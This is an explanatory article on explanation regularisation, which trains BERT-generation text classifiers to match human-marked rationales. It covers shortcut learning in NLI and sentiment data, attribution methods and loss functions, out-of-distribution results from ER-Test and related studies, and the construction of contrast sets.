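# Testing whether language models trained on human rationales generalise: unseen datasets, contrast sets and functional tests

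## Training with human rationales, and what ordinary test accuracy leaves out

Explanation regularisation (ER) trains a language model on both the right answer to each training example and the words that a person marked as the reasons for that answer. Researchers have applied it mainly to text classification, where a model assigns a piece of text one label from a short fixed list. The models are mostly neural networks of the BERT generation, which are trained first on a large body of general text and then on labelled examples of a single task. They output a score for each label and do not generate text. Researchers hope that a model that relies on the right words will stay accurate on text unlike its training data.

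Most of the evidence comes from two tasks. Sentiment analysis means deciding whether a text, typically a film or product review, is positive or negative. Natural language inference (NLI) means deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SNLI, a large NLI dataset. The premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" follows from the premise, so it is labelled entailment. Another hypothesis says that she sells the sticks to provide for her family, which may or may not be true, so it is labelled neutral. A third, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", is labelled contradiction.

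To measure how well a model does such a task, researchers randomly hold back part of the dataset, train the model on the rest, and count how many of the held-back examples it gets right. The held-back examples are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source as the training data, so they have the same patterns and flaws.

### Shortcuts

SNLI shows how annotators' habits can make labels predictable. Crowd workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. They seem to have relied on routines. They contradicted a caption by adding a word like "not" or "nobody", wrote something merely possible by adding a purpose, and wrote something that must be true by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It could not have been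 doing inference without the premises, but it still got 67% of SNLI right, while always guessing the most common label would get 34%. On MNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it got about 53%, compared with 35% for guessing.

Such a pattern, which predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, is called a shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied another shortcut, which is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. They counted 2,158 examples in MNLI's training data where this works and 261 where it fails, so a model that adopts it loses little accuracy there. They then built sentence pairs on which it fails, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Four models that did well on MNLI's own test data, including BERT, mostly got under 10%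 of such pairs right, where random guessing would get 50%. These pairs are out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model trained on MNLI. The term covers both text from a different source and text constructed in a different way.

The problem persists long after BERT stopped being a strong model. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers which see only the hypothesis also succeed on NLI data that language models wrote, so crowd workers cannot be the only cause. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) name dialect markers as a cue that text classifiers still learn in ordinary training and that worsens their out-of-distribution performance.

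A pattern in the data can offer a shortcut without a given model using it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test for this directly by editing the pattern out of an example, keeping the meaning, and checking whether the probability of the associated label drops. BERT trained on MNLI depended on nine of the ten patterns they tested, and RoBERTa, a related model with stronger general training, depended on six. One pattern ("always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis) raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold in the data but did not affect either model.

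On sentiment analysis, the same check found no dependence. The patterns it found were sentiment words, which go with the label because they are what the task measures. Sentiment models may still use shortcuts, though. Ravuru and Srivastava checked only one training run of BERT, and their method can only find patterns that a line of code can detect, which leaves out things like topic and style.

### Equal accuracy, different rules

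Suppose that in a collection of film reviews, most people who mention the acting liked the film. One model trained on the collection has learned to treat "superb" as a sign of praise, and another has learned to treat "acting" as one. Both label "the acting is superb" as positive. If the two words predict the label equally well in this collection, both models will have the same accuracy on the held-back reviews, and collecting more reviews from the same source will not help to tell them apart. Testing them on "the acting is dreadful" would help, because the second model would still label it positive.

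*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Which model it returns then depends on details nobody meant to matter, such as the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. In the paper's experiments on images, medical records and language, changing only the seed left ordinary test scores unchanged but shifted the results on tests built to probe particular behaviour.

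They distinguish this from an older and more familiar failure, in which the shortcut carries real information about the label in the training data. Their example is a skin cancer model that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. A model that ignores the ink loses useful information, so its ordinary test accuracy should fall.

ER is meant to change the rule a model uses, and ordinary test accuracy reflects that change only on familiar examples where the old and new rules disagree. If the two rules fit familiar text equally well, moving a model from the bad rule to the good one leaves its accuracy there unchanged. If the shortcut is informative, a successful move should lower ordinary accuracy slightly. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor measure of ER's benefit in both cases.

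*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that underspecified problems need extra task-specific information. A human rationale is one example. A person's mark under "superb" separates the "superb" model from the "acting" model, which the label "positive" alone cannot do. The paper also cautions that a model can do well on unfamiliar data by accident, so a high score on any OOD test is evidence, but not proof, that the model learned a good rule.

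### What people mark

A human rationale is the words of an input that a person marks as the reasons for the correct label. Researchers store it as one number per word, 1 for a marked word and 0 for any other. If a person marks only "superb" in "the acting is superb", the rationale is (0, 0, 0, 1). Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, collected an early set by having annotators highlight the parts of film reviews that gave reasons to see the film or avoid it.

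The instructions told annotators that they need not mark everything. The most sparing annotator marked an average of five passages per review, and the most thorough marked eleven. So a label of 1 is decent evidence that a word matters, but a label of 0 can mean either that the word is irrelevant or that the annotator had already marked enough evidence.

Three of the four annotators whom Zaidan and colleagues timed took roughly twice as long to give a label with reasons as to give the label alone. A faster method is to compile a list of words with strongly positive or negative meanings and have a program mark them wherever they occur. *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the drawbacks with a sentence that opens with "Painful to watch", followed by a "but" and praise for two riveting performances. An expert who graded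 the words gave "riveting" 0.9, "but" 0.7 and "painful" only 0.1. The word list marks "painful" and "riveting" equally and misses "but". When Huang and colleagues applied such a list to a standard set of film review sentences, more than two fifths of the training sentences had no marked words.

A word list is not tied to any one dataset, which could help on unfamiliar text. For NLI, though, it is hard to see what the list would contain, because a phrase that supports entailment in one sentence pair may support contradiction in the next, as Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*.

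### What the model used: three estimates

ER compares the human rationale with a machine rationale, which gives each input word a score estimating how much it influenced the model's answer. The procedure that computes these scores is called an attribution method. Researchers have no agreed way to determine a model's reasons from its internals, so every attribution method gives an estimate, and two methods can disagree about the same answer. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared three attribution methods in a study of many ER variants.

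Input times gradient roughly estimates how much each word contributes to a label's score. A language model turns each word into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the gradient gives the rate at which the score changes as each number changes. The method multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products for each word. If a word's vector held just two numbers, 2 and −1, with gradients 0.3 and 0.1, the word's contribution would be 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. One backward pass through the network, an operation already used in training, gives the estimates for all words. They are rough because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and removing a word is a large change.

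The top-layer attention method takes the attention weights of a model's last layer as the machine rationale. BERT and its relatives are Transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, the vector at every position takes in information from other positions, in proportions set by attention weights that are never negative and sum to one. The method takes almost no extra computation because the model already computes these weights. But by the last layer the vectors have been mixed many times, so a high weight on "acting" may reflect information that came from "superb" several layers earlier. For this reason, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, call the method local, unlike input times gradient, which covers the whole network. They found that a model can satisfy an explanation loss on its top-layer attention without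 changing what its predictions are based on.

The third option is a learned extractor, an additional component trained to output the importance scores. Its training can reward plausibility, meaning a close match with the human rationale, and faithfulness, meaning a match with what drives the classifier. Joshi and colleagues left out faithfulness because of the computation it required. Little then ties the extractor's scores to the classifier's behaviour, which may partly explain poor results with this option.

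### The training objective

In ordinary training, a program measures how wrong the model's label scores are and adjusts the network to make them less wrong. The measure is the task loss, usually cross-entropy, which is large when the correct label gets a low probability. ER adds a second term:

total loss = task loss + λ × explanation loss

The explanation loss grows with the mismatch between the human rationale and the machine rationale computed for the correct label. The researcher chooses its weight, λ. If λ is zero, the model is trained on labels alone, which gives the baseline. If λ is far too high, the task loss has no practical effect and the model ends up guessing. Human rationales are used only during training, and at test time the model receives plain text.

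Several formulas can serve as the explanation loss. In these formulas, *m* is a word's machine score, *h* is its human mark and *n* is the number of words.

- Mean squared error: (1/*n*) × the sum over all words of (*m* − *h*)²
- Mean absolute error: (1/*n*) × the sum over all words of |*m* − *h*|
- Order loss: the sum over the marked words of [min(*m*/*M* − 1, 0)]², where *M* is the highest score of any unmarked word

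In the earlier example, "the acting is superb", the human rationale is (0, 0, 0, 1). A model might produce the machine rationale (0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.5), which puts slightly more weight on "acting" than on "superb". The squared differences are 0.01, 0.36, 0.01 and 0.25, which sum to 0.63 and have a mean of 0.1575. The absolute differences sum to 1.3 and have a mean of 0.325. Only "superb", the one marked word, counts towards order loss. Its value of 0.5/0.6 − 1 is about −0.167, which gives about 0.028 when squared. The table adds two other machine rationales for the same sentence.

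| Machine rationale | Squared error | Absolute error | Order loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.5) | 0.1575 | 0.325 | 0.028 |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.7) | 0.1175 | 0.275 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.31) | 0.1865 | 0.3975 | 0 |

In the second row, "superb" has risen to 0.7 and overtaken "acting". Order loss is now zero, so it does not push the model to use "acting" any less. The other two losses stay positive until every marked word scores exactly 1 and every other word exactly 0. This requirement is much stricter, because it rules out any use of unmarked words and makes all marked words equally important.

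Training with squared error also mainly reduces the largest mismatches, while absolute error gives large and small ones equal weight. Lowering "acting" from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces the squared error by 0.0275, but lowering "the" from 0.1 to 0 reduces it by only 0.0025. Each of these changes reduces the absolute error by 0.025.

The choice of loss depends a good deal on how far one trusts that words labelled zero are unimportant. Huang and colleagues designed order loss for rationales from word lists, which may leave an essential "but" unmarked, so pushing its score to zero would be a mistake. The drawback is that order loss also accepts the third row, where the model spreads its scores almost evenly over the sentence and both other losses are higher than at the start, because 0.31 is more than 0.3. Joshi and colleagues suspect that order loss may be too relaxed for this reason.

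Attention weights sum to one, so two marked words can never both have a weight of 1. When Ferreira and colleagues train on attention, they therefore divide the human rationale's ones and zeros by the number of marked words. They leave these values undivided for input times gradient.

### From 2007 to 2022

Zaidan and colleagues used a much simpler classifier, a support vector machine, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. For every training review they made copies with one highlighted passage deleted, and they trained the classifier to be more confident about the full review than about the copies. Deleting a passage weakens the evidence for the label but does not reverse it, so the copies are not contrast sets in the later sense. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on held-back reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. They argued, as researchers still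 do, that weights can fit the labels well but agree badly with the annotator's reasons, and that pushing the classifier towards those reasons should help it generalise if the annotator is right. *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) added a statistical model of how an annotator chooses what to highlight, so that the highlights become evidence about the classification rule itself.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, applied the idea to neural networks, but had people mark the inputs that should not matter instead of those that should. An added loss term shrinks the gradients with respect to those inputs. In their smallest experiment, they made tiny images in which either of two rules separates the classes perfectly, one about the four corner pixels and the other about three pixels in the top row. Trained on labels alone, the network learned the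 corner rule every time. With a penalty on the corner gradients, it learned the top-row rule instead.

In a second experiment, they put a grey patch in a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network got 99.6% of the training images right and 55% of the test images. When it was penalised for relying on the patches, test accuracy returned to about 96%, which is what the same network reaches on ordinary digits. These are strong results, but the conditions were favourable because the experimenters had planted the shortcut and knew exactly which pixels to mark. A person highlighting a film review doesn't know which shortcuts a model is likely to learn.

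For text, the gains of 2007 did not carry over to stronger models. Katakkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that rationales had improved in-distribution accuracy only negligibly since BERT. Perhaps such models have already learned from their general training that "superb" is praise, so it helps less when a person points it out. Katakkar and colleagues conjectured that rationales might instead help out of distribution, as they had in the image experiments.

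Earlier ER papers had tested out-of-distribution performance on a small scale, if at all. In 2022, Joshi and colleagues built the ER-Test framework to test it systematically, using three kinds of test: other datasets for the same task, contrast sets (small edits to test examples that change the right answer), and functional tests (inputs constructed to probe one ability, such as handling negation). These tests were needed because in-distribution accuracy barely distinguished the methods. On film review sentences from the same source as the training data, eighteen combinations of attribution method and loss scored between 93.8% and 94.9%, and the baseline scored 94.2%.

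## Tests on unseen datasets

Researchers can test whether a model's rule works outside its training data by scoring the model on a different dataset for the same task. They train the model on one dataset, such as sentences from film reviews, and use only that dataset's development set, a portion reserved for tuning, to choose the learning rate, λ and when to stop training. They then score the model on other datasets, such as restaurant reviews, without further training. To test ER, they train one model with the explanation loss and one without it, then compare the two on each unseen dataset. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) follows the same steps with models that write out their explanations.

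The rule about tuning makes λ harder to choose. Models trained with different values are almost tied on familiar text, and using the restaurant reviews to choose between them would mean the reviews were no longer an unseen dataset.

### What changes between datasets

The usual training set for sentiment is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), made up of short snippets from film reviews that average about 25 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Ferreira and colleagues report higher averages for the datasets they test on. The full-length film reviews in the Movies dataset average 786 tokens, even after truncation at 1,024. Yelp reviews, which cover restaurants and other businesses, average 168, and Amazon reviews of films and television average 107.

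The labelling rules differ too. SST's labels come from annotators who read and rated the text, while Yelp and Amazon labels come from the reviewer's star rating. Someone who enjoyed a meal may give four stars but write mostly about the parking. That review is labelled positive, although an annotator who saw only the text might well disagree.

All of these differences affect the score at once, so a drop can't be traced to any one of them. Similarity of topic doesn't predict the score well either. When Ferreira and colleagues trained a baseline on SST, it scored 94.4 on both SST's own test set and Yelp, where the subject is different and the texts are several times longer. It scored 83.9 on the Amazon reviews, which are about films, like SST's, and are shorter than Yelp's.

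Part of that last drop may come from the scoring, which uses macro F1. The F1 score for a label combines two shares: the share of examples given that label that really have it, and the share of examples that really have it that the model found. Macro F1 averages these scores over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Since 77.5% of the Amazon reviews are positive, mistakes on the few negative ones can lower the score a lot. Careless star ratings could also contribute, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

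This matters less for comparing ER with a baseline, because the changes are the same for both models, but it makes a gain harder to interpret. If ER helps on Movies, the model may have stopped relying on a shortcut, or it may just have become better at finding a few informative words in a very long text.

### The design of ER-Test

Joshi and colleagues used the same basic set-up for all three kinds of test in ER-Test. The model was BigBird-Base, a relative of BERT that accepts inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, which full film reviews require. For sentiment, they trained it on SST and tested it on Amazon product reviews, Yelp and Movies. For NLI, they trained it on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which crowd workers also highlighted words and wrote explanations, and tested it on MNLI. They combined three attribution methods with six explanation losses to make eighteen ER variants, and trained each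 variant and a baseline with three seeds.

A program derived the rationales in SST from annotators' sentiment ratings, rather than from words that people had highlighted. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) explain in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* that annotators had rated every phrase in each sentence's grammatical tree from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive). The program works down from the whole sentence and marks a phrase if its rating is higher than those of all its parts. For example, it marks every word in "the greatest family-oriented", including "the". On average, it marks 46% of the tokens in SST, whereas the annotators of e-SNLI highlighted 21%.

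Three of the six losses are squared error, absolute error and order loss. Joshi and colleagues define the other three as follows, where *m* is again a word's machine score and *h* its human mark.

- Huber loss: half the squared error as long as the mean absolute error is below 1, and a straight line beyond that
- Binary cross-entropy: −(1/*n*) × the sum over all words of *h* log *m*
- KL divergence: (1/*n*) × the sum over all words of *h* log(*h*/*m*)

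The loss functions differ less than one might expect. Before computing the loss, Joshi and colleagues multiply the attribution scores by 100 and pass them through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The mean absolute error then never reaches 1, so Huber loss is always half the squared error. The formulas for cross-entropy and KL divergence are identical when the human label *h* can only be 1 or 0, because a marked word contributes −log *m* to both, where *m* is the model's score, and an unmarked word contributes nothing. But these two losses gave quite different results, so the code probably used other versions. Standard binary cross-entropy, for instance, also penalises high scores on unmarked words.

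Joshi and colleagues also fixed λ at 1 for every loss, although the losses differ in size. For "the acting is superb" with machine rationale (0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.5), Huber loss is 0.08, squared error 0.16, absolute error 0.33 and standard cross-entropy 0.46. Their comparison of losses therefore partly reflects how heavily each one was weighted against the task loss. Loss size could also affect when training ended, because they stopped once the sum of task loss and explanation loss on the development set no longer improved.

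### Results on sentiment

The table shows the baseline and five of the eighteen ER variants. Sentiment scores are accuracy, and the two NLI columns are macro F1.

| Training | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 94.22 | 90.72 | 92.07 | 89.83 | 76.18 | 46.15 |
| Input times gradient, absolute error | 94.11 | 92.02 | 94.55 | 95.50 | 78.77 | 52.41 |
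| Input times gradient, order loss | 94.37 | 89.47 | 87.95 | 84.50 | 79.11 | 55.26 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.89 | 92.18 | 94.75 | 96.17 | 76.94 | 50.26 |
| Attention, order loss | 94.92 | 91.45 | 93.90 | 95.50 | 76.76 | 50.66 |
| Learned extractor, cross-entropy | 94.05 | 86.37 | 83.55 | 74.67 | 69.05 | 40.94 |

All the models score near 94 on SST, but their scores differ more on the unseen datasets. Input times gradient with absolute error beats the baseline by about two and a half points on Yelp and nearly six on Movies, where it makes fewer than half as many mistakes. Attention was the most dependable attribution method for this task, with all six of its variants beating the baseline on all three unseen datasets.

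Other variants scored below the baseline on Movies, the learned extractor with cross-entropy by fifteen points and input times gradient with order loss by five. Their SST test scores did not predict these drops. The model that scored worst on Movies reached 94.05 on SST, close to the 94.11 of input times gradient with absolute error.

It is less clear how much of the improvement is real, since the baseline's runs on Movies had a standard deviation of 6.79 points. Ferreira and colleagues closely repeated the experiment with fifteen seeds. They also trained BigBird on SST with absolute error, but chose λ from three values instead of fixing it. They report macro F1, which should be close to accuracy on Yelp and Movies because both datasets are evenly split between positive and negative.

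| Training (fifteen seeds) | Yelp | Movies | IMDb | Amazon films and TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 94.41 | 91.01 | 91.20 | 83.89 |
| Input times gradient | 94.72 | 91.11 | 91.30 | 84.29 |
| Attention | 95.09 | 93.10 | 91.87 | 84.10 |

All the changes are still positive, but most are under one point, and the largest is about two. On Yelp, the ER models score about the same as in ER-Test, but the gain is smaller because the baseline is over two points better. On Movies, the baseline is slightly better and the ER models are several points worse. For input times gradient, the gain falls from almost six points to a tenth of a point.

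### Did absolute error win because it is moderate?

Joshi and colleagues found that absolute error gave the best overall results on unseen sentiment data with each attribution method, and they offer an explanation. Marked words are not all equally important, so a model should be free to give them different scores. In their view, most of the losses punish every departure from the human rationale heavily, which may make the model overconfident about which words matter in unfamiliar text. Since they suspect order loss of being too relaxed, absolute error would be the happy medium. (Their list of overly strict losses includes absolute error itself and leaves out squared error, presumably by mistake.)

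The premise is reasonable, given that "the" counts as a reason in "the greatest family-oriented". But the arithmetic supports the opposite conclusion, because squared error mainly punishes large mismatches and so leaves more room for gradations than the other loss. The scaling leaves little room under any loss, since a raw score of 0.05 becomes 0.99 after the sigmoid.

The results also don't fit well with the explanation that order loss is simply too lax. If it were, it should also fail when applied to attention, but there it reached 93.90 on Yelp and 95.50 on Movies. The choice of loss made little difference with attention. Averaged over the three unseen datasets, the six variants ranged from about 93.4 to 94.4, compared with 90.9 for the baseline.

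Another possible explanation is that absolute error works better with unreliable marks. Suppose the program marks "the" in 30% of sentences and the model can't tell which. Squared error is lowest when the model gives the word a score of 0.3, while absolute error is lowest at 0. A model trained with absolute error therefore learns to ignore occasional marks, which could help when a program has derived the rationales from phrase ratings, although the experiments don't test this.

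Chance could also account for much of the difference between losses. Huber loss is squared error at half the weight, so comparing the two shows roughly how much scores vary when the loss barely changes. With input times gradient, they differ by less than two points on every unseen sentiment dataset. With the learned extractor, the least stable method, they differ by six points on Movies and more than seven on Yelp. Absolute error beat squared error by 5.5 points on Movies with input times gradient, but that lead may be mostly chance, since even its lead over the baseline nearly vanished in the fifteen-seed repeat.

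### Natural language inference

ER-Test's largest gains on NLI came from input times gradient. Five of the six losses raised the MNLI score from 46.15 to between 52 and 55, and order loss, which did so badly on sentiment with this method, scored highest at 55.26. The same five also gained almost three points on e-SNLI, so here some of the benefit was visible on familiar data. Attention gave smaller gains on MNLI, between two and five points, and the learned extractor mostly scored near or below the baseline.

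An earlier study of the same task started from a much stronger baseline and found much smaller effects. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) trained BERT on e-SNLI's about 550,000 examples, using both the highlighted words and the written explanations. A word in the premise or hypothesis counts as marked if it also appears in the explanation, unless it is a common word such as "the". For example, one premise is "Wet brown dog swims towards camera", and the hypothesis is that a dog is sleeping in his bed. The annotator explained that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims, which marks "dog" in both sentences, "swims" in the premise and "sleeping" in the hypothesis.

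Stacey and colleagues then divided each mark by the number of marks, giving each of these four words a target of 0.25, and used a squared-error loss to train the attention weights towards the targets. These are the attention weights of a marker at the start of the input, whose final vector the classifier uses to choose a label. BERT has twelve sets of attention weights, called heads, in each layer. The researchers first supervised each head of the last layer on its own, then kept the three that helped most. Supervising all twelve also helped, but less, possibly because heads have different functions and work less well when all are trained for the same one.

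The table shows average accuracy over 25 seeds. SNLI-hard contains the SNLI test examples that a classifier gets wrong if it sees only the hypothesis. MNLI has two evaluation sets with different kinds of text, neither of which the model has trained on. People wrote the ANLI examples to fool existing models. McCoy and colleagues built the HANS sentence pairs to defeat the word-overlap shortcut.

| Test set | Baseline | Supervised attention | Change |
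|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 | +0.40 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | +0.79 |
| MNLI matched | 72.28 | 73.19 | +0.91 |
| MNLI mismatched | 72.52 | 73.36 | +0.84 |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.40 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | +1.59 |

With 25 seeds, the gains on SNLI, SNLI-hard and MNLI are well established. The gain on HANS is the largest but the least certain, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of test sets. On ANLI, both models do no better than guessing among three labels, so that result gives little information about ER.

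SNLI-hard is the easiest of these sets to interpret. Its examples come from the SNLI test set, so the photo captions, style and labelling rules are the same. The main difference is that the hypothesis alone no longer helps the model predict the label. The baseline loses over ten points on SNLI-hard, and attention supervision recovers less than one. On MNLI, it recovers about one point of a seventeen-point loss. Training on rationales makes these models a little more robust, but most of the loss remains.

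Stacey and colleagues also tested whether any constraint on attention would have worked as well, by training with the targets shuffled among the words of each sentence. Accuracy fell below the baseline, to 89.50% on SNLI, 78.84% on SNLI-hard and a little over 71% on MNLI, so it matters which words the loss favours. They suspect that the unshuffled targets help by making the model attend more to the premise. The premise and the separator after it received 23% of the last layer's attention from the opening marker in the baseline, and 51% with all twelve heads supervised. The shift also appeared one layer down, where no loss had acted directly on the attention weights.

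They compared their method with an adapted version of LIREx, which generates an explanation for each possible label and uses four models with about four times as many parameters in total. LIREx gained more on the familiar dataset, SNLI (1.02 points), but lost 0.85 points on the unseen MNLI, so testing on SNLI alone would have favoured the method that generalises worse.

Attention supervision raised MNLI scores by less than one point in the study by Stacey and colleagues, while input times gradient raised them by up to nine in ER-Test. But ER-Test's best ER model, at 55, is still about 17 points below Stacey and colleagues' BERT baseline, which was trained without rationales. One study reports macro F1 and the other accuracy, but the labels are close to balanced, so this is unlikely to explain the gap. A model that starts at 46 also has many more easy mistakes left to correct. Stacey and colleagues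 likewise found a smaller gain with DeBERTa, a stronger model than BERT. It scored 92.59% on SNLI without rationales and 92.69% with them, a quarter of BERT's gain. For NLI, the smaller estimate seems the better guide to what rationales add to a well-trained model.

### New topics under the same labelling rules

Kamp and colleagues extended attention supervision to four models of similar size, with three seeds each: BERT, the newer ModernBERT, and two that read text from left to right, Pythia and GPT-Neo. One of their tasks isolates the effect of topic better than a switch from SST to Yelp does. The model decides whether a sentence contains an argument about a subject such as the minimum wage. The dataset has one version in which the training and test sentences cover the same subjects, and another in which the test subjects are new. The labelling rules are the same in both.

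The BERT baseline had an F1 score of 0.81 on familiar subjects and 0.69 on new ones. Attention supervision raised these to about 0.82 and 0.79, closing most of the gap. This effect is much larger than any that Stacey and colleagues found. The rationales here are unusually informative and come close to defining the task, because they mark the text that annotators had identified as the argument, and a sentence without an argument has no marked words.

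None of the other three models benefited from rationales on new subjects. Pythia lost 7%, and ModernBERT and GPT-Neo lost 3% each. Their baselines had shown little or no gap between familiar and new subjects, so perhaps they did not rely heavily on topic and the rationales had little to correct. But they had room to improve, since all three scored around 0.7 on new subjects, well below what BERT reached with supervision. Kamp and colleagues mostly used default training settings, which may not have suited every model. ModernBERT's baseline scored only 0.75 on SST, compared with 0.90 for BERT's. ModernBERT's failure to benefit and BERT's gain are therefore both weak evidence about whether rationales help newer models.

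## Contrast sets

An unseen dataset differs from the training data in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what a gain on it reflects. A contrast set instead consists of one test example and minimally edited versions of it, most of which have a different correct label. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed the method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* and applied it to ten existing datasets.

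Contrast sets suit ER well because their edits mostly replace the words a person would mark as reasons. A model that relies on those words should change its answer when they change, while one that relies on something else in the text probably won't.

### How experts build them

Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who made a dataset also write its contrast sets. They start by listing the abilities the dataset is meant to test. For a dataset about the order of events in news stories, the list might include verb tense and words such as "before" and "once". They then draw examples from the test set, edit each one slightly so that the right answer changes, and record the new label.

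Take an invented film review and its edited partner:

- Original (positive): "I went in with low hopes, but the acting is superb and the two hours flew by."
- Edited (negative): "I went in with low hopes, and the acting is dreadful and the two hours dragged by."

Replacing only "superb" would produce a muddled review by someone who hated the acting but enjoyed the film. The editor therefore also changes "but" and "flew", and leaves the rest alone, including "low hopes" and "acting". A model that has learned to treat "acting" as praise will label both versions positive, and one that treats "low hopes" as criticism will label both negative, so each model gets exactly one version right.

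The real edits are similar. In one film review from the website IMDb, the edit changed "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused" and "quite sick" to "quite happy".

Some edits deliberately keep the label. In one sentence from the event-order dataset, an astronaut's career followed a normal path once NASA had picked her. Moving the "once" clause to the front keeps the order of events the same, while replacing "once" with "before" reverses it. A model that orders events by their position in the text can't get all three versions right.

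The editors do not look at any model's answers while they work, because they might otherwise collect sentences that fool that model. Contrast sets differ from adversarial examples, in which an attacker looks for a change that alters the model's answer but not the correct answer.

### The definition

Let *x* be a test example and *d*(*x*, *x*′) the distance between it and another text *x*′. Gardner and colleagues define the local decision boundary around *x* as

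{(*x*′, *y*′) : *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε}

where *y*′ is the correct label of *x*′ and ε is a small number. In words, it is the collection of all texts close to *x*, each with its correct label. "Boundary" is a slightly odd name for a collection of texts, but the collection does determine where the correct label changes. A contrast set is any sample from it, usually chosen so that *y*′ differs from the label of *x*.

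In practice, experts judge which edits are small without computing *d*, and two experts may well choose different edits. Because nobody can write down every text near *x*, a model with a perfect score on a contrast set may still be wrong on nearby texts that the set leaves out. A mistake on the set does prove that the model is wrong somewhere near *x*.

### Cost, difficulty and validity

For most of the ten datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand edits. Film reviews took roughly seven minutes each, with three annotators spending about 70 hours writing and checking 588 edited reviews. Edits for a grammatical parsing task took 10 to 15 minutes, because few sentences allowed the required change and the annotator had to redo part of the grammatical analysis afterwards.

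The table gives results for six of the ten datasets. Each model was at or near the state of the art in 2020 and had been trained on the original dataset. Consistency is the percentage of contrast sets in which the model gets every member right, including the original. The other scores are accuracy or a related measure, depending on the dataset.

| Dataset and task | Model, original | Model, edited | Consistency | People, original | People, edited |
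|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM: is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref: questions that turn on what a pronoun refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES: applying a stated cause and effect to a new case | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| DROP: questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | not tested | not tested |
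| English parsing: which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | not tested | not tested |

Scores fell on all ten datasets, with drops ranging from 4.6 points on PERSPECTRUM to 25.7 on DROP. The drops could mean that the edited examples are harder, or that some of their labels are wrong. To check this, Gardner and colleagues answered at least a hundred original examples from each of four datasets, and one edited version of each example. None of them answered examples they had written themselves. On film reviews, their score fell by 0.4 points while BERT's fell by 9.6, so people find the edited reviews about as easy as the originals.

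The Quoref result is less clear because people lost 6.8 points, almost half as much as the model. Part of the model's drop may therefore come from harder or faulty questions. The people tested were also researchers who knew the project, and ordinary readers might find the edits more confusing. A stricter check is to have other people label the edited examples without relying on the editor's label, as two further annotators did for every edited claim in PERSPECTRUM.

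### Edits by rule and by language model

Li and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, replaced the human editor with a program. The program parses a sentence into its grammatical structure and a formal representation of its meaning. It has seven rules for changing this representation, each covering one linguistic phenomenon, and can combine them to make more complicated edits. A grammar of English then turns each changed representation back into possible sentences, and the program selects the best one.

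In an invented example, a rule that swaps subject and object would turn "The doctor paid the actor" into "The actor paid the doctor". Swapping the words directly would often produce the wrong pronoun forms ("Him paid she") or verb endings, so the program changes the parsed structure and uses the grammar to generate the new sentence.

The grammar ensures that the new sentence is grammatical, but not that the new label is right, because in NLI the label depends on both the premise and the hypothesis. Suppose the premise is that the doctor paid the actor. The hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor" follows from it, but the swapped version, "The actor paid the doctor", does not. If the premise is instead that the two paid each other, both hypotheses follow. A rule that automatically changed the label after a swap would be right in the first case and wrong in the second.

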